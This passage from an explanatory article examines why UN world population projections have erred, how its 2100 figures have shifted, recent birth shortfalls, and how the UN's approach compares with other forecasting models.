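For the world as a whole, the projections had too many births and too many deaths by nearly equal amounts, which helped to keep the total close. The age structure was still wrong, because too many births means too many children and too many deaths mostly means too few old people. UN projections for Europe and Northern America 15 years ahead had 12 per cent too many children under 5 and 12 per cent too few people aged 80 or over. Khan's *A comparative analysis of the accuracy of the United Nations population projections* also found the largest errors among the youngest and the oldest in six Southeast Asian countries. A projection with too many children can have the right total at first and be too high a generation later, when those children are projected to have children of their own.

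The UN also underestimated births at times. Keilman found that its forecasts from the early 1980s were slightly too low worldwide, and that from 1975 on it expected about 1.9 fewer births per 1,000 people in China than there actually were.

### How country errors cancel

The error in the world total is the average of the country errors, weighted by population:

E = Σ s(i) × e(i)

Here E is the percentage error for the world, s(i) is country i's share of the actual world population, and e(i) is the percentage error for that country. Suppose the world consisted of three countries, with actual populations of 1,000 million, 500 million and 20 million. The projection is 3 per cent too high for the first, 2 per cent too low for the second and 40 per cent too high for the third. The errors are +30, −10 and +8 million, so the projected world total is 28 million, or 1.8 per cent, above the actual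 total of 1,520 million. The average country error, ignoring signs, is 15 per cent.

Past projections have been least accurate for small countries, which hardly affect the world total. Errors have been smallest for countries with more than 100 million people, which have about 60 per cent of the world's population. Errors in projected migration cancel out in the world total but affect the regional figures. Keilman found that projections had too many young adults in Latin America and too few in Northern America, and suggested that at least some of those missing from Latin America had moved north.

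Errors cancel less when they are correlated, as in the 1960s, when birth rates in Europe, Northern America and Latin America all began to fall unexpectedly. The 1968 edition did not project these declines and overestimated India's growth. It has the largest error in the Council's test of projections for 2000.

### The changing figure for 2100

Nobody can check the UN's projections for 2100 yet, but comparing them shows how much its view has changed. The comparison here includes both long-range reports and regular editions because, before 2010, projections in the regular editions ended at 2050.

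| Published as | Projected peak | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 long-range report | none before 2100 | 11.2 |
| 2004 long-range report | 9.2 billion in 2075 | 9.1 |
| 2010 edition | none before 2100 | 10.1 |
| 2012 edition | none before 2100 | 10.9 |
| 2015 edition | none before 2100 | 11.2 |
| 2017 edition | none before 2100 | 11.2 |
| 2019 edition | none before 2100 | 10.9 |
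| 2022 edition | 10.4 billion in 2086 | 10.4 |
| 2024 edition | 10.3 billion in 2084 | 10.2 |

In 2004 the UN had already projected a population peak, but the 2022 edition was the first regular one with a peak before 2100. The current series of cuts began in 2019 and has lowered the projection for 2100 by a billion people in seven years. The UN also cut its projections in the late 1990s, and the National Research Council named those cuts as a main reason for renewed public interest in forecasts.

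Between 2004 and 2015 the UN raised its projection of world population in 2100 by more than 2 billion. Almost all of the increase was in Africa, based on the regional figures in its 2004 report and in *World Population Prospects* (2015).

| Population in 2100 (billions) | 2004 report | 2015 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.25 | 4.39 |
| Asia | 5.02 | 4.89 |
| Europe | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.73 | 0.72 |
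| Northern America | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Oceania | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| World | 9.06 | 11.21 |

The 2004 report assumed that fertility in eastern, middle and western Africa would be close to replacement by 2050. By 2015 the UN expected 3.1 births per woman across Africa in the late 2040s. Patrick Gerland of the UN Population Division, Adrian Raftery and other demographers had explained the new outlook in a 2014 *Science* paper, *World population stabilization unlikely this century*. The paper gave an 80 per cent chance that the 2100 population would be between 9.6 and 12.3 billion, and it is the source of the UN's earlier figure of around 30 per cent for the chance of a peak this century. The planning news site Planetizen reported at the time that one reason for the new outlook was that an expected fall in sub-Saharan fertility had not happened.

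Since then, the UN has instead lowered its projections for Africa. Its 2022 edition projected about 3.9 billion people there in 2100, half a billion fewer than the 2015 edition. For Nigeria, the projection for 2100 fell from 914 million in the 2012 edition to 477 million in the 2024 edition. That cut of 437 million equals more than half of the net reduction in the world total over the same period. Our World in Data found that the latest revision lowered the projections for Asia, Africa and Latin America, but raised them for Europe and Northern America, which offset part of the reduction.

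The projection for 2050 has been steadier and has mostly risen. It was 8.9 billion in the 2002 edition and 9.1 billion in the next one, according to UN News' *World population to reach 9.1 billion in 2050, UN projects* (2005). It rose to 9.3 billion in the 2010 edition and 9.7 billion in the 2015 edition, and is still about 9.7 billion. The recent cuts therefore almost entirely affect the years after 2050.

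The UN's stated probabilities have changed more than its projected totals. In 2015 the UN put the chance that growth would end before 2100 at roughly 23 per cent, and in 2024 at 80 per cent. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, one that stands at 23 per cent will later reach 80 per cent at most 29 per cent of the time (23 ÷ 80), so the jump is a sizeable surprise but does not prove that the method was bad. The UN's lower assumption about long-run fertility probably accounts for some of it. The projected total for 2100 has stayed inside the 95 per cent range of 9.5 to 13.3 billion that the UN gave in 2015, though it is now near the bottom.

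### Why projections overshoot

Long projections depend on the level at which fertility is assumed to settle. For decades the UN's demographers assumed it would settle at replacement, partly because any level permanently below that eventually leads to extinction. The population path to 2050 in the 2004 report is almost the same as in an earlier long-range projection based on the UN's 1998 edition. In the earlier projection, fertility returned to replacement soon after 2050 and population kept growing. In the 2004 projection, fertility fell to 1.85 births per woman in each country and took a century to recover, and population peaked in 2075. With long-run fertility 0.2 births per woman below replacement, the 2004 report has a quarter as many people in 2300 as in its main projection, and with fertility 0.3 above replacement it has four times as many. The 2010 edition again assumed that fertility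 in all countries would converge to replacement, and on that condition it projected 10 billion people by 2100 (United Nations, *World Population to reach 10 billion by 2100*, 2011).

Data on falling births also arrive late. Suppose fertility is dropping by 0.1 births per woman each year and the latest survey is four years old. A forecaster who takes the survey figure as current starts 0.4 births too high, and will probably also underestimate the pace of the fall. The National Research Council found that mistaken starting levels accounted for half of the explained variation in fertility errors, and that projections were better where a recent survey existed. In Europe, for example, births began to drop sharply around 1965, and the UN forecasts that start from 1965 and 1970 were too high by 3.0 and 2.0 births per 1,000 people. Comparing the 2024 edition's projections with births registered since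 2022 would help show whether the same lag has inflated them.

Starting populations can also be too high. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, where forecasters had expected 123 million. If the census was right, every earlier projection for Nigeria had started with far too many people, including too many future mothers. The difference of 35 million was less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so the effect on the world total was modest.

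Errors in the starting figures work in both directions, as the 1953 census in China shows. Keilman separated them from other errors by following each age group through time. If a projection starts with 5 per cent too many people aged 35 to 39, it will have about 5 per cent too many aged 40 to 44 five years later, even if its birth and death rates are correct. He subtracted this inherited error from the later error and attributed the rest to the assumptions. In Africa hardly anything was left, so the errors there came mainly from the starting figures, which had too few young adults and older people. In Europe and Northern America the correction made little difference, because the starting figures were good and the assumptions about births and deaths were wrong. The method treats the two kinds of error as independent, but they are not always. After the Chinese census, for instance, the UN also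 cut its assumed death rates.

Unforeseen deaths are the remaining cause of error, and AIDS is the main example. Projections for sub-Saharan Africa overestimated life expectancy 20 years ahead by almost 5 years on average. The Council suggests that the epidemic, weak economies and slow-growing health systems may all have contributed. In the Soviet Union, life expectancy stagnated after 1970 while the UN kept projecting gains. Elsewhere, forecasters usually expected people to die sooner than they did, which offset some of the error from projecting too many births.

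The UN then overcorrected for AIDS. In its 2002 edition, it added AIDS deaths for 53 countries and projected that African life expectancy would fall by about a year in the following decade. But African life expectancy rose by 6 years in the 2000s, according to the UN. The excess projected deaths are probably one reason the 2002 edition's figure for 2025 was too low.

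## Births recorded since the latest projections

Countries with good birth registration publish their totals within months, so demographers can already compare the first years of the UN's projections with actual births. The UN projected too many births in most of these countries, with South Korea a partial exception.

The 2022 edition's projections begin in January 2022 and the 2024 edition's in January 2024, so births in 2022 and 2023 can be used to test only the older projections.

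| Births per woman | UN figure | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2023 | about 0.9 (WPP 2022) | 0.72 |
| Colombia, 2023 | about 1.7 (WPP 2022) | 1.2 |
| Thailand, 2024 | 1.2 (WPP 2024) | 1.0 |
| Turkey, 2024 | above 1.48 until at least 2100 (WPP 2024) | 1.48 |

The recorded rate for South Korea comes from Kim (2024), who reported the national statistics office's figures for Bloomberg. The other recorded rates, and the UN figures for Thailand and Turkey, come from The world this wiki, a website that summarises published articles, so they are second-hand and rounded. Rounding could account for half of Thailand's gap, but it cannot explain the gaps for the other countries.

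### Colombia, Thailand, China and South Korea

Colombia has one of the largest gaps between UN estimates and recorded births. The Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* gives a UN estimate of 705,000 births and a national count of 510,000, which is 28 per cent lower. The count is probably for 2023, because Colombia One's *Concern for Sharp Decline in Colombia's Births* gives lower totals of about 454,000 for 2024 and 433,678 for 2025.

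Colombia's own statisticians also missed the fall. They had projected 13.9 births per 1,000 people for 2023, but the actual rate was 9.9, according to Banco de la República, the central bank. The bank also cites an estimate that about 1 million more people left the country than arrived in 2022 and 2023, and concludes that the population may already have shrunk in both years. The national projection had the decline starting in 2052. In its 2024 edition, the UN Population Division still listed Colombia among the countries with the largest relative growth to 2054, out of those whose populations it expected to peak by then.

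Thailand registered 462,240 births in 2024, down 11 per cent from 519,000 the year before, according to The Thaiger's *Population decline*. Births fell by 21 per cent in Chile over about a decade, and by around a third in Uruguay and Argentina, according to *Americas Quarterly* figures cited by Deseret News (2025). Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who collects these countries' official statistics, first noticed in 2019 that the UN's figures for Latin America were too high. The University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three* quotes *The Atlantic*, which describes the gaps of the past few years as "downright alarming".

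China had fewer than 8 million births in 2025, and its birth rate fell by 17 per cent in a year, according to a press report in the WomanStats database on the situation of women (*Latest items for BR-DATA-1*, 2026). That is a fall of about 1.6 million births. The UN had expected births in all 63 countries whose populations have already peaked, including China, to fall by about 4 million over thirty years. But a single year is a poor guide in China, because most of 2025 fell in the Year of the Snake, which many parents consider unlucky, and most of 2024 in the Year of the Dragon, which many consider lucky. The average of the two years, somewhat under 9 million, is a better measure.

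Births in South Korea recovered after 2023. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Updated Population Estimates and Projections for 34 Countries* (2024) put the country's fertility rate at 0.68 for 2024, down from 0.72. Instead the rate rose for the first time in nearly a decade, and after a second rise in 2025 it is around 0.8, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The UN's 2024 edition put the 2024 rate just below 0.75, which was closer than the Census Bureau's figure but now looks slightly too low. Part of the recovery may be temporary. The News International's *South Korea records first birthrate growth in nearly a decade* attributes a 1.0 per cent rise in marriages in 2023 to a post-pandemic boost, and births in South Korea tend to follow marriages by one or two years.

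### What the shortfall does to the world total

According to Aris, Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick found that 37 countries together recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The UN must therefore have projected about 17.7 million births in these countries, roughly 13 per cent of the 134 million a year that its figures imply for the world.

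The shortfall is about 1.2 per cent of the world's births. If the UN is right about every other country, the shortfall lowers the world fertility rate from 2.25 to about 2.22. Ten years of such shortfalls would leave the world with about 16 million fewer people, or 0.2 per cent of today's population.

Fernández-Villaverde estimates in the Washington Examiner that global fertility in 2024 was 2.18 children per woman, just below the 2.21 he calculates as the global replacement rate. The shortfall in registered births explains only about 0.03 of the 0.07 difference between his estimate and the UN's. The rest presumably comes from countries outside the 37, where records are usually poorer.

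### The case against the rebound

These gaps alone hardly change projected fertility in the 2080s, because the UN's model moves countries towards a long-run average after their fertility decline. If a country's fertility today is 0.2 births per woman lower than the UN thought, the difference shrinks to about 0.05 after sixty years at the speed that Raftery and colleagues estimated. The gaps would matter more if the Division took them as a reason to lower the long-run average.

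The United States is one of the 39 countries that the UN cites as evidence for a rebound in fertility, but its fertility rate has fallen from 1.9 births per woman in 2010 to 1.6. The United Kingdom's rate fell from 1.91 in 2012 to 1.40 in 2024, with one small rise in 2021, according to the Office for National Statistics. Births in Italy fell for the seventeenth year in a row in 2025, to 355,772, and by another 1.1 per cent in the first seven months of 2026 (official figures reported in The Straits Times' *Italy's births set to sink to a record low in 2026*, 2026). Japan's rate fell for the tenth year in a row in 2025, to 1.14. Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025* puts the decline about 15 years ahead of expectations.

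Singapore's falling fertility is hard to reconcile with the UN's argument that better social and economic opportunities will raise fertility, because the country is rich and its government has long paid people to have children. Its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and births fell by 11.4 per cent in 2025, to 29,864, according to Tan (2026) in *Singapore births fall to lowest since independence*.

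In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) separated fertility in 236 countries since 1950 into a common trend and a trend for each country. The common trend peaked in 1978. Of the country trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. They conclude that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1 births per woman.

That conclusion does not contradict the current UN projection, which assumes only 1.4 births per woman by 2100 for the countries past their peak. The disagreement is over smaller differences. In the paper's conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reproduces in the mailing-list post *New Paper*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in northern Europe. The UN's average for the 39 countries in 2100 is 1.62. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect "a small rebound from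 tempo effects", meaning a recovery once women stop postponing births, but not much more.

*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* gives similar results for the near future. In 2023, 44 of the 130 populations it covers had fewer than 1.5 births per woman. Its neural network projects a modest average rise for these 44, with all of them still below 1.5 in 2038. The UN projects that nine of them will rise above that level.

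If the projected rebound in fertility failed only in countries whose populations have already peaked, the world total would change little. In the UN Population Division's scenario where every country keeps its 2023 fertility rate, these countries have roughly 1.15 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.4 in the medium scenario. That is 18 per cent fewer births per woman, but the group will account for only 6.7 per cent of the world's births. This would remove just over 1 per cent of births worldwide, plus somewhat more because there would be fewer mothers.

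This matters more for countries where fertility is still falling, because the UN's model bases their long-run fertility on the same 39 countries. If fertility in India and Nigeria eventually settled at 1.2 births per woman instead of 1.6, each generation there would be a quarter smaller than projected.

### Later births and fewer births

The main argument for the rebound is that annual fertility rates fall when women postpone births, even if they end up with as many children. Suppose 1,000 women are born every year, and each has one child at 26 and another at 30. There are 2,000 births a year, and the fertility rate is 2.0. Now suppose women born from 1996 onwards have both children a year later, at 27 and 31. Women born in 1995 have their first child in 2021, and women born in 1996 have theirs in 2023, so nobody has a first child in 2022. Births that year fall to 1,000 and the rate falls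 to 1.0. The rate falls to 1.0 again in 2026, when nobody has a second child. In every other year it is 2.0, and every woman still has two children.

Real delays are more gradual. If the average age at childbearing rises by r years every calendar year, and women have as many children as before, then

annual rate = completed family size × (1 − r)

Completed family size is the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. If it is 2.0 and the average age at childbearing rises by 0.1 years per year, the annual fertility rate is 1.8 until the delay ends, then returns to 2.0. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a correction for this effect in 1998. The economist Vistesen, in *Falling global fertility, how far and how fast?*, applied it to UN data and found a relatively pronounced postponement effect worldwide.

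By the same formula, Thailand's rate of 1.0 would be compatible with a completed family size of 1.6 only if the average age at childbearing rose by 0.375 years every year, or almost four years in a decade. At a more usual pace of 0.1 to 0.2 years a year, a rate of 1.0 corresponds to a family size of 1.1 to 1.25. Postponement is therefore a reason to expect a small rebound in the lowest-fertility countries, but hardly a rebound to 1.6.

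In *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from WPP 2024*, UN demographers Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025) calculated completed family size for women born between 1935 and 2055 in every country. They found that rises and falls in the annual fertility rate often had little effect on completed family size and never changed it suddenly. The UN Population Division has since published a technical paper on the same subject.

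This is good evidence against reading too much into one bad year, but much weaker evidence for the rebound. A woman's childbearing years span more than three decades, so one year's rates can hardly change her generation's total. Women born after the mid-1970s had not finished having children when the UN made its estimates, so the estimates of their family size depend partly on the disputed projection.

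Older research favoured the postponement argument. Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng (2013), in *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world*, studied 37 developed countries and found that changes in the timing of births were largely responsible for the low annual fertility rates of the preceding decades. More recent work has found that families are getting smaller. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, document lower completed fertility and more childlessness across generations. Fallesen, Hellstrand and colleagues, in *Not just later, but fewer*, describe falling completed fertility in the Nordic countries.

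*Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) compares Latin American women born in the mid-1950s with those born in the mid-1970s. The younger women had children later and had substantially fewer of them, mainly because mothers had smaller families rather than because more women were childless. Most of these women had finished having children before the recent steep falls in fertility, so the study cannot show how much of those falls comes from women postponing births.

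The age of mothers also does not show whether women are postponing births or having fewer children. More than one in three births in 2023 were to women aged 30 or older, up from one in four in 1990, according to Spoorenberg and Skirbekk's *Fertility postponement is not a universal correlate of fertility decline*. In the United States, the birth rate has reached a record low even though women aged 30 to 45 are having more children, as Mann (2026) reports in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*. Both patterns could mean that women are catching up on postponed births, but the share of births to older women also rises when younger women have fewer children. Our World in Data's *Completed cohort fertility rate* (2025) ends with women born in 1974, and women born in 1995 will not complete their families until about 2045.

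### Short records and missing records

A few years of births are weak evidence of how the population will change over sixty years. The women who will have children in the 2070s are not yet born, and forecasters who extrapolate recent bad news can overshoot, as the UN did with AIDS deaths in 2002 and the Census Bureau did with South Korea.

Most of the growth before the peak will also come from countries where nobody can make this comparison reliably. Across 194 countries, civil registration covers 77 per cent of births and vital statistics only 63 per cent, according to figures cited in *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025). The two figures differ because some registered births never reach the national statistics.

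Incomplete registration can hide a trend in births or create a false one. If the share of births that a country registers rises from 60 to 65 per cent while the number of births stays the same, recorded births rise by 8 per cent. For this reason, the UN Statistics Division (2026) marks national figures as incomplete when they cover less than 90 per cent of births or deaths.

Some of the surveys that the UN's demographers use for such countries point to a slower decline than expected. The 2024 edition found this in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Yemen, which together have well over half a billion people. At around 30 births per 1,000 people, these five would have some 17 million births a year, about as many as the UN expected in the 37 countries with shortfalls. The 2024 edition already includes their higher figures, so they do not offset the newer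 shortfalls elsewhere. But if the UN is still underestimating births in the five by 9 per cent, the two errors would roughly cancel out in the world total.

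## What other models project from similar data

Most other recent projections put the world population peak earlier than the UN does, and lower. Their peaks fall between about 2050 and about 2080, at 8.6 to about 10.2 billion people. The forecasters start from nearly the same population as the UN, so they disagree mainly about future fertility.

The best-known alternative projection comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020), in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, projected that world population would peak at 9.73 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.79 billion by 2100. IHME updated its fertility forecasts in 2024, in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*.

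The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna and the nearby International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) produce the population projections that climate researchers use most. *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version. In its middle scenario, the population peaks around 2080 and falls by just 2.4 per cent by 2100, according to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). IIASA's percentages imply about 10.2 billion people at the peak and 10.0 billion in 2100, close to the UN's projections.

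Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection is much further from the UN's. They project a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News' *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026).

| | Peak year | Peak size (billions) | Fertility in countries below replacement | Fertility in sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 edition | 2084 | 10.3 | recovers slowly and only in part | falls at a pace estimated from each country's record and the world pattern |
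| Wittgenstein Centre and IIASA | around 2080 | about 10.2 | moves towards 1.75 in the long run | falls as schooling spreads |
| Vollset and colleagues (IHME) | 2064 | 9.7 | completed family size never rises | falls as schooling and contraception spread, and reaches replacement in 2063 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 2056 | 9.0 | small rebound at most | keeps falling fast |

The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie projects a peak of 8.9 billion by 2053 in a July 2026 press release, *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*. The lowest figure comes from Earth4All, a campaigning research initiative that used a model of the whole world economy. Its *Global population could peak below 9 billion in 2050s* gives a peak of 8.6 billion in 2050 if economic development continues much as it has in the past 50 years. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024 and was adding about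 70 million a year, so it will pass 8.6 billion around 2030 unless growth collapses. The US Census Bureau's 2026 projection is reportedly about 10.23 billion people in 2060, close to the UN's path.

### Schooling and contraception

The UN's model forecasts fertility only from past fertility. Vollset and colleagues forecast it from two of its likely causes, women's schooling and access to contraception. They also forecast completed family size instead of the annual fertility rate, because it is steadier. In countries with fertility below replacement between 1965 and 2017, the annual rate rose in 29.4 per cent of country-years (one country in one year), while completed family size rose in 13.9 per cent.

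For women born in a given year in a given country, the model is:

C = β₀ + β₁ × m + s(e) + η

C is the average number of children the women have by age 50. m is the share whose need for modern contraception is met, among women who want no children, no more children or none yet. e is the women's average years of schooling. Vollset and colleagues measure m and e when the women are 25. β₀ and β₁ are constants, s is a smooth curve, and η is the part of C that schooling and contraception don't explain.

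Suppose women in an invented country have 5.5 children on average. Over two generations, schooling rises from 4 to 12 years, which lowers the average by 2.0 on the curve s, and met need for contraception rises from 40 to 80 per cent, which lowers it by another 0.8. The forecast is then 2.7 children. If the country's women have always had 0.4 more children than women elsewhere with the same schooling and contraception, that 0.4 is part of η, and the central forecast keeps roughly that gap. Both the 5.5 and the 2.7 already include it.

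The forecasters project schooling and met need for contraception by continuing each country's past rate of change, giving more weight to recent years. They then spread the average number of children women have over their lifetimes across their childbearing ages to get annual births.

Schooling and met need for contraception together account for 80.5 per cent of the variation in completed family size across countries and 48 years. Some of that fit is expected, because schooling rose and fertility fell almost everywhere over the same period. The relationship also describes the past fall from high fertility better than it can describe fertility in a country where nearly all women have finished secondary school. Vollset and colleagues also tested their model on past years and found smaller errors than with the UN's method, but no such test can cover an 80-year horizon.

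### Projecting each level of schooling separately

KC and colleagues divide every country's population into six levels of schooling, from none to post-secondary, and project each group with its own birth, death and migration rates. Total fertility can then fall as more women move into the groups that have fewer children. Suppose women without schooling have 6 children on average and women with secondary schooling have 3. If 20 per cent of women have secondary schooling and the rest have none, the country averages 5.4 children per woman. If the share with secondary schooling rises to 60 per cent, the average falls to 4.2, although fertility within each group is unchanged.

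The forecast therefore depends on how many children stay in school. KC and colleagues project the share of pupils at each level who go on to the next. In the middle scenario, these shares follow the average historical experience of all countries. A second scenario holds them at their 2020 values. In a third, every country meets the UN's goal of universal secondary schooling by 2030, an assumption KC and colleagues call unrealistic for countries with very low education. In that scenario, Niger soon overtakes Germany in the share of school leavers who go on to higher education.

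Vollset and colleagues ran a scenario in which every country meets the UN's goals for schooling and contraception, and it gives a world population of 6.29 billion in 2100. The scenario is weak as a forecast because many countries are not on track to meet the goals.

KC and colleagues took their starting populations, by age and sex, from the UN's 2022 edition, so those populations are not an independent check on the UN.

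### Continuing recent trends

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model splits fertility into a common trend and country-specific trends, without using schooling or contraception to explain the decline. The population peak in 2056 presumably comes from continuing the country trends, and their steepness depends on which years count as recent. According to Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, Fernández-Villaverde dates an acceleration of the decline to around 2014, so a trend fitted mostly to the past decade falls faster than one fitted to the past forty years.

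The recent fall in fertility has mostly taken place in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). This complicates projections based on schooling. If women with little schooling are having fewer children without getting more of it, the change can enter IHME's formula only through η, the unexplained part. A projection by level of schooling will also be too high if it does not lower the fertility rate within each group fast enough.

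Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick offer an untested conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because women have whole numbers of children, a few different decisions can change the average a lot. If, out of 100 women, 15 have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two, 20 have three and 5 have four, the average is 1.8. If those with three or four stop at two, the average falls to 1.5. If ten women with two children also have none instead, it falls to 1.3.

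The economics blog Marginal Revolution responds that birth control is probably a cause, with a lag, because a common trend peaked in 1978, and that economic and social constraints make birth control harder to get than superficial accounts suggest. That reading would favour IHME's model, which includes contraception.

### Where the gap with the UN comes from

Vollset and colleagues projected 2.1 billion fewer people in 2100 than the UN's 2019 edition, which had 10.88 billion. They attribute about 0.7 billion of the gap, a third, to a faster fall in fertility in sub-Saharan Africa. They attribute the other 1.4 billion or so to lower fertility in countries where it is or will be below replacement, especially China and India. The UN projected 3.78 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa and IHME about 3.1 billion, which fits this split.

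The UN has since cut its projection for 2100 to 10.2 billion, closing about a third of the gap. Its projections for China and Nigeria are now lower than IHME's. Vollset and colleagues projected 732 million people in China in 2100, while the UN's 2024 edition projects about 630 million. They projected 791 million in Nigeria, with a 95 per cent interval from 594 million to 1.06 billion, while the UN now projects 477 million. The remaining gap of 1.4 billion must therefore come from other countries, most likely in South Asia, because IHME projects that fertility there will fall from 2.27 births per woman in 2017 to 1.33 in 2100. On that path, the region's population peaks in 2049 and falls by almost a third by the end of the century.

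The Wittgenstein projections, by contrast, have risen. The 2013 version projected a peak of 9.4 billion around 2070 and a population of 9.0 billion in 2100, 1.9 billion below the UN's projection at the time. The difference is now about 0.2 billion. KC and colleagues left their long-range assumptions largely unchanged but updated the starting populations and recent trends. They also found that schooling had spread faster than expected in some countries, such as China, but had stalled in others, especially among the least developed. Stalled schooling in high-fertility countries probably explains part of the increase.

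This agreement supports the UN's projection less than it appears to, because the two groups may have reached similar totals with different errors. The Wittgenstein forecasters expect schooling to lower African fertility, and they also expect fertility to recover more in low-fertility countries than the UN now does.

IHME's 95 per cent interval for 2100 runs from 6.8 to 11.8 billion, which includes the UN's figure. Unlike the UN's interval, it also allows for errors in the starting population. Vollset and colleagues put the 2017 population at between 7.39 and 7.87 billion, about 3 per cent either side of their central estimate.

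### Whether low fertility recovers

Vollset and colleagues object to the UN's assumed rebound in fertility because the UN estimated it from countries where fertility had already risen, leaving out Thailand, South Korea, Canada and Greece, where it had not. The UN's model then moved low-fertility countries towards about 1.75 births per woman. The 39 countries now in that group are projected to average 1.62 in 2100, so the Division has partly accepted the objection.

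The objection predates IHME's model. Raftery and colleagues report that critics of the 2010 edition argued that, in countries where the UN expected fertility to recover, national statistical agencies projected lower fertility than the UN did and the research literature gave no reason to expect a short-term rise. The critics also said that experts in a survey expected a smaller rise and that women's stated intentions did not indicate that they wanted more children soon. Raftery and colleagues also report that a UN expert meeting in 2009 had assessed the new fertility method favourably.

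In its defence, the UN argues that fertility has already recovered in some countries, and that a model that rules this out is inconsistent with part of the record. *Long-term population projections* notes that almost all countries that have fallen below replacement have stayed there, but this does not contradict the UN's argument, because a country whose fertility rises from 1.3 to 1.5 births per woman is still below replacement. Two thirds of people already live in countries with fewer than two births per woman, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, so the question affects most of the world.

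*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* allows a comparison over a shorter period. It covers 130 countries and territories and weights average fertility by population.

| | Average births per woman | Populations below 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, 2023 | 1.98 | 19 |
| UN, 2038 | 1.81 | 11 |
| Neural network, 2038 | 1.76 | 12 |
| IHME's updated forecast, 2038 | 1.66 | 24 |

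The neural network has no built-in rule about recovery, but like the UN's model it projects that some of the lowest fertility rates will rise. Both models base this on the same past rises, so neither would predict a lasting change in behaviour. By 2038 the UN and IHME projections already differ by 0.15 births per woman, or about 8 per cent of births from the same number of women.

### How fast fertility falls in sub-Saharan Africa

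Sub-Saharan Africa has most of the world's high-fertility countries and will account for a growing share of the world's births. Vollset and colleagues expect the region's fertility to stay above replacement until 2063. The Wittgenstein Centre has also long projected a much faster decline in fertility there than the UN has, because it expects schooling to spread.

The UN projects a slower fertility decline because of its method. When the Division replaced its preset curves with a statistical model in 2010, the new projections showed African fertility falling more slowly than demographers had expected, according to Raftery and colleagues. This result was credible because the fast African decline that the UN assumed in its 2004 report had not happened.

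A forecast that uses schooling also has to forecast schooling. KC and colleagues had to revise theirs both up and down within ten years. The UN's method avoids this step, but it misses changes in schooling that have not yet affected births.

Recent evidence does not settle the dispute. The UN found faster fertility declines than it expected in some African countries, such as Nigeria, which favours the rival models, and slower declines in others, such as Ethiopia, which favours the UN. IHME's forecasts look most extreme in some high-fertility countries outside the region. Vollset and colleagues forecast that fertility will fall from 6.0 births per woman in 2017 to 1.65 in 2100 in Afghanistan, and from 4.5 to 1.4 in Yemen, but the UN has since found slower declines than it expected in both.

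The case for an early peak is weakest in sub-Saharan Africa because the data there are weakest. Eberstadt and Norrick write in *Peak Human Is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (2026) that birth rates are falling in nearly every place with the statistics to track them, but most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks those statistics. Fertility there may be falling as fast as in Latin America, but this can't be confirmed from registered births.

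### Objections to the IHME model

The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka criticised IHME's projections soon after they appeared, questioning the data and the plausibility of some results. Sobotka also co-authored the Wittgenstein projections with KC, so he is an expert but not a neutral one.

Some of IHME's country projections are hard to believe. Latvia and Estonia had almost the same fertility in 2017, 1.58 and 1.57 births per woman, and IHME projects 1.37 and 1.48 for 2100. Yet it projects that Latvia will lose 78 per cent of its people and Estonia 37 per cent. Fertility cannot explain most of that difference, so it must come largely from assumed migration. The projected population of the United Arab Emirates falls from 9.7 million to 3.5 million, although it depends almost entirely on how many foreign workers the country admits. The uncertainty interval for China runs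 from a fall of 68 per cent to a rise of 6 per cent.

Such results have little effect on the world total, because migration cancels out and most of the countries are small. The forecasts for India and China affect it far more.

Since 2020, fertility in several countries has fallen below even IHME's forecasts. Vollset and colleagues estimated South Korea's rate at 1.24 births per woman in 2017 and forecast the same rate for 2100, but it is now around 0.8. They forecast 1.45 for Colombia in 2100, and it recorded 1.2 in 2023. Some of these low annual rates reflect postponed births, but birth registers have given little support to critics who thought the model's fertility forecasts too low. The model's formula also keeps completed family size above one child per woman, a floor that may prove too high in East Asia.

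### What a peak in the 2050s would require

The UN's momentum figures provide a rough test of the peak of 9.0 billion in 2056. If every country had moved to replacement fertility in 2024 and death rates fell as the UN projects, world population would still reach about 9.9 billion by 2054, about 0.9 billion above that peak.

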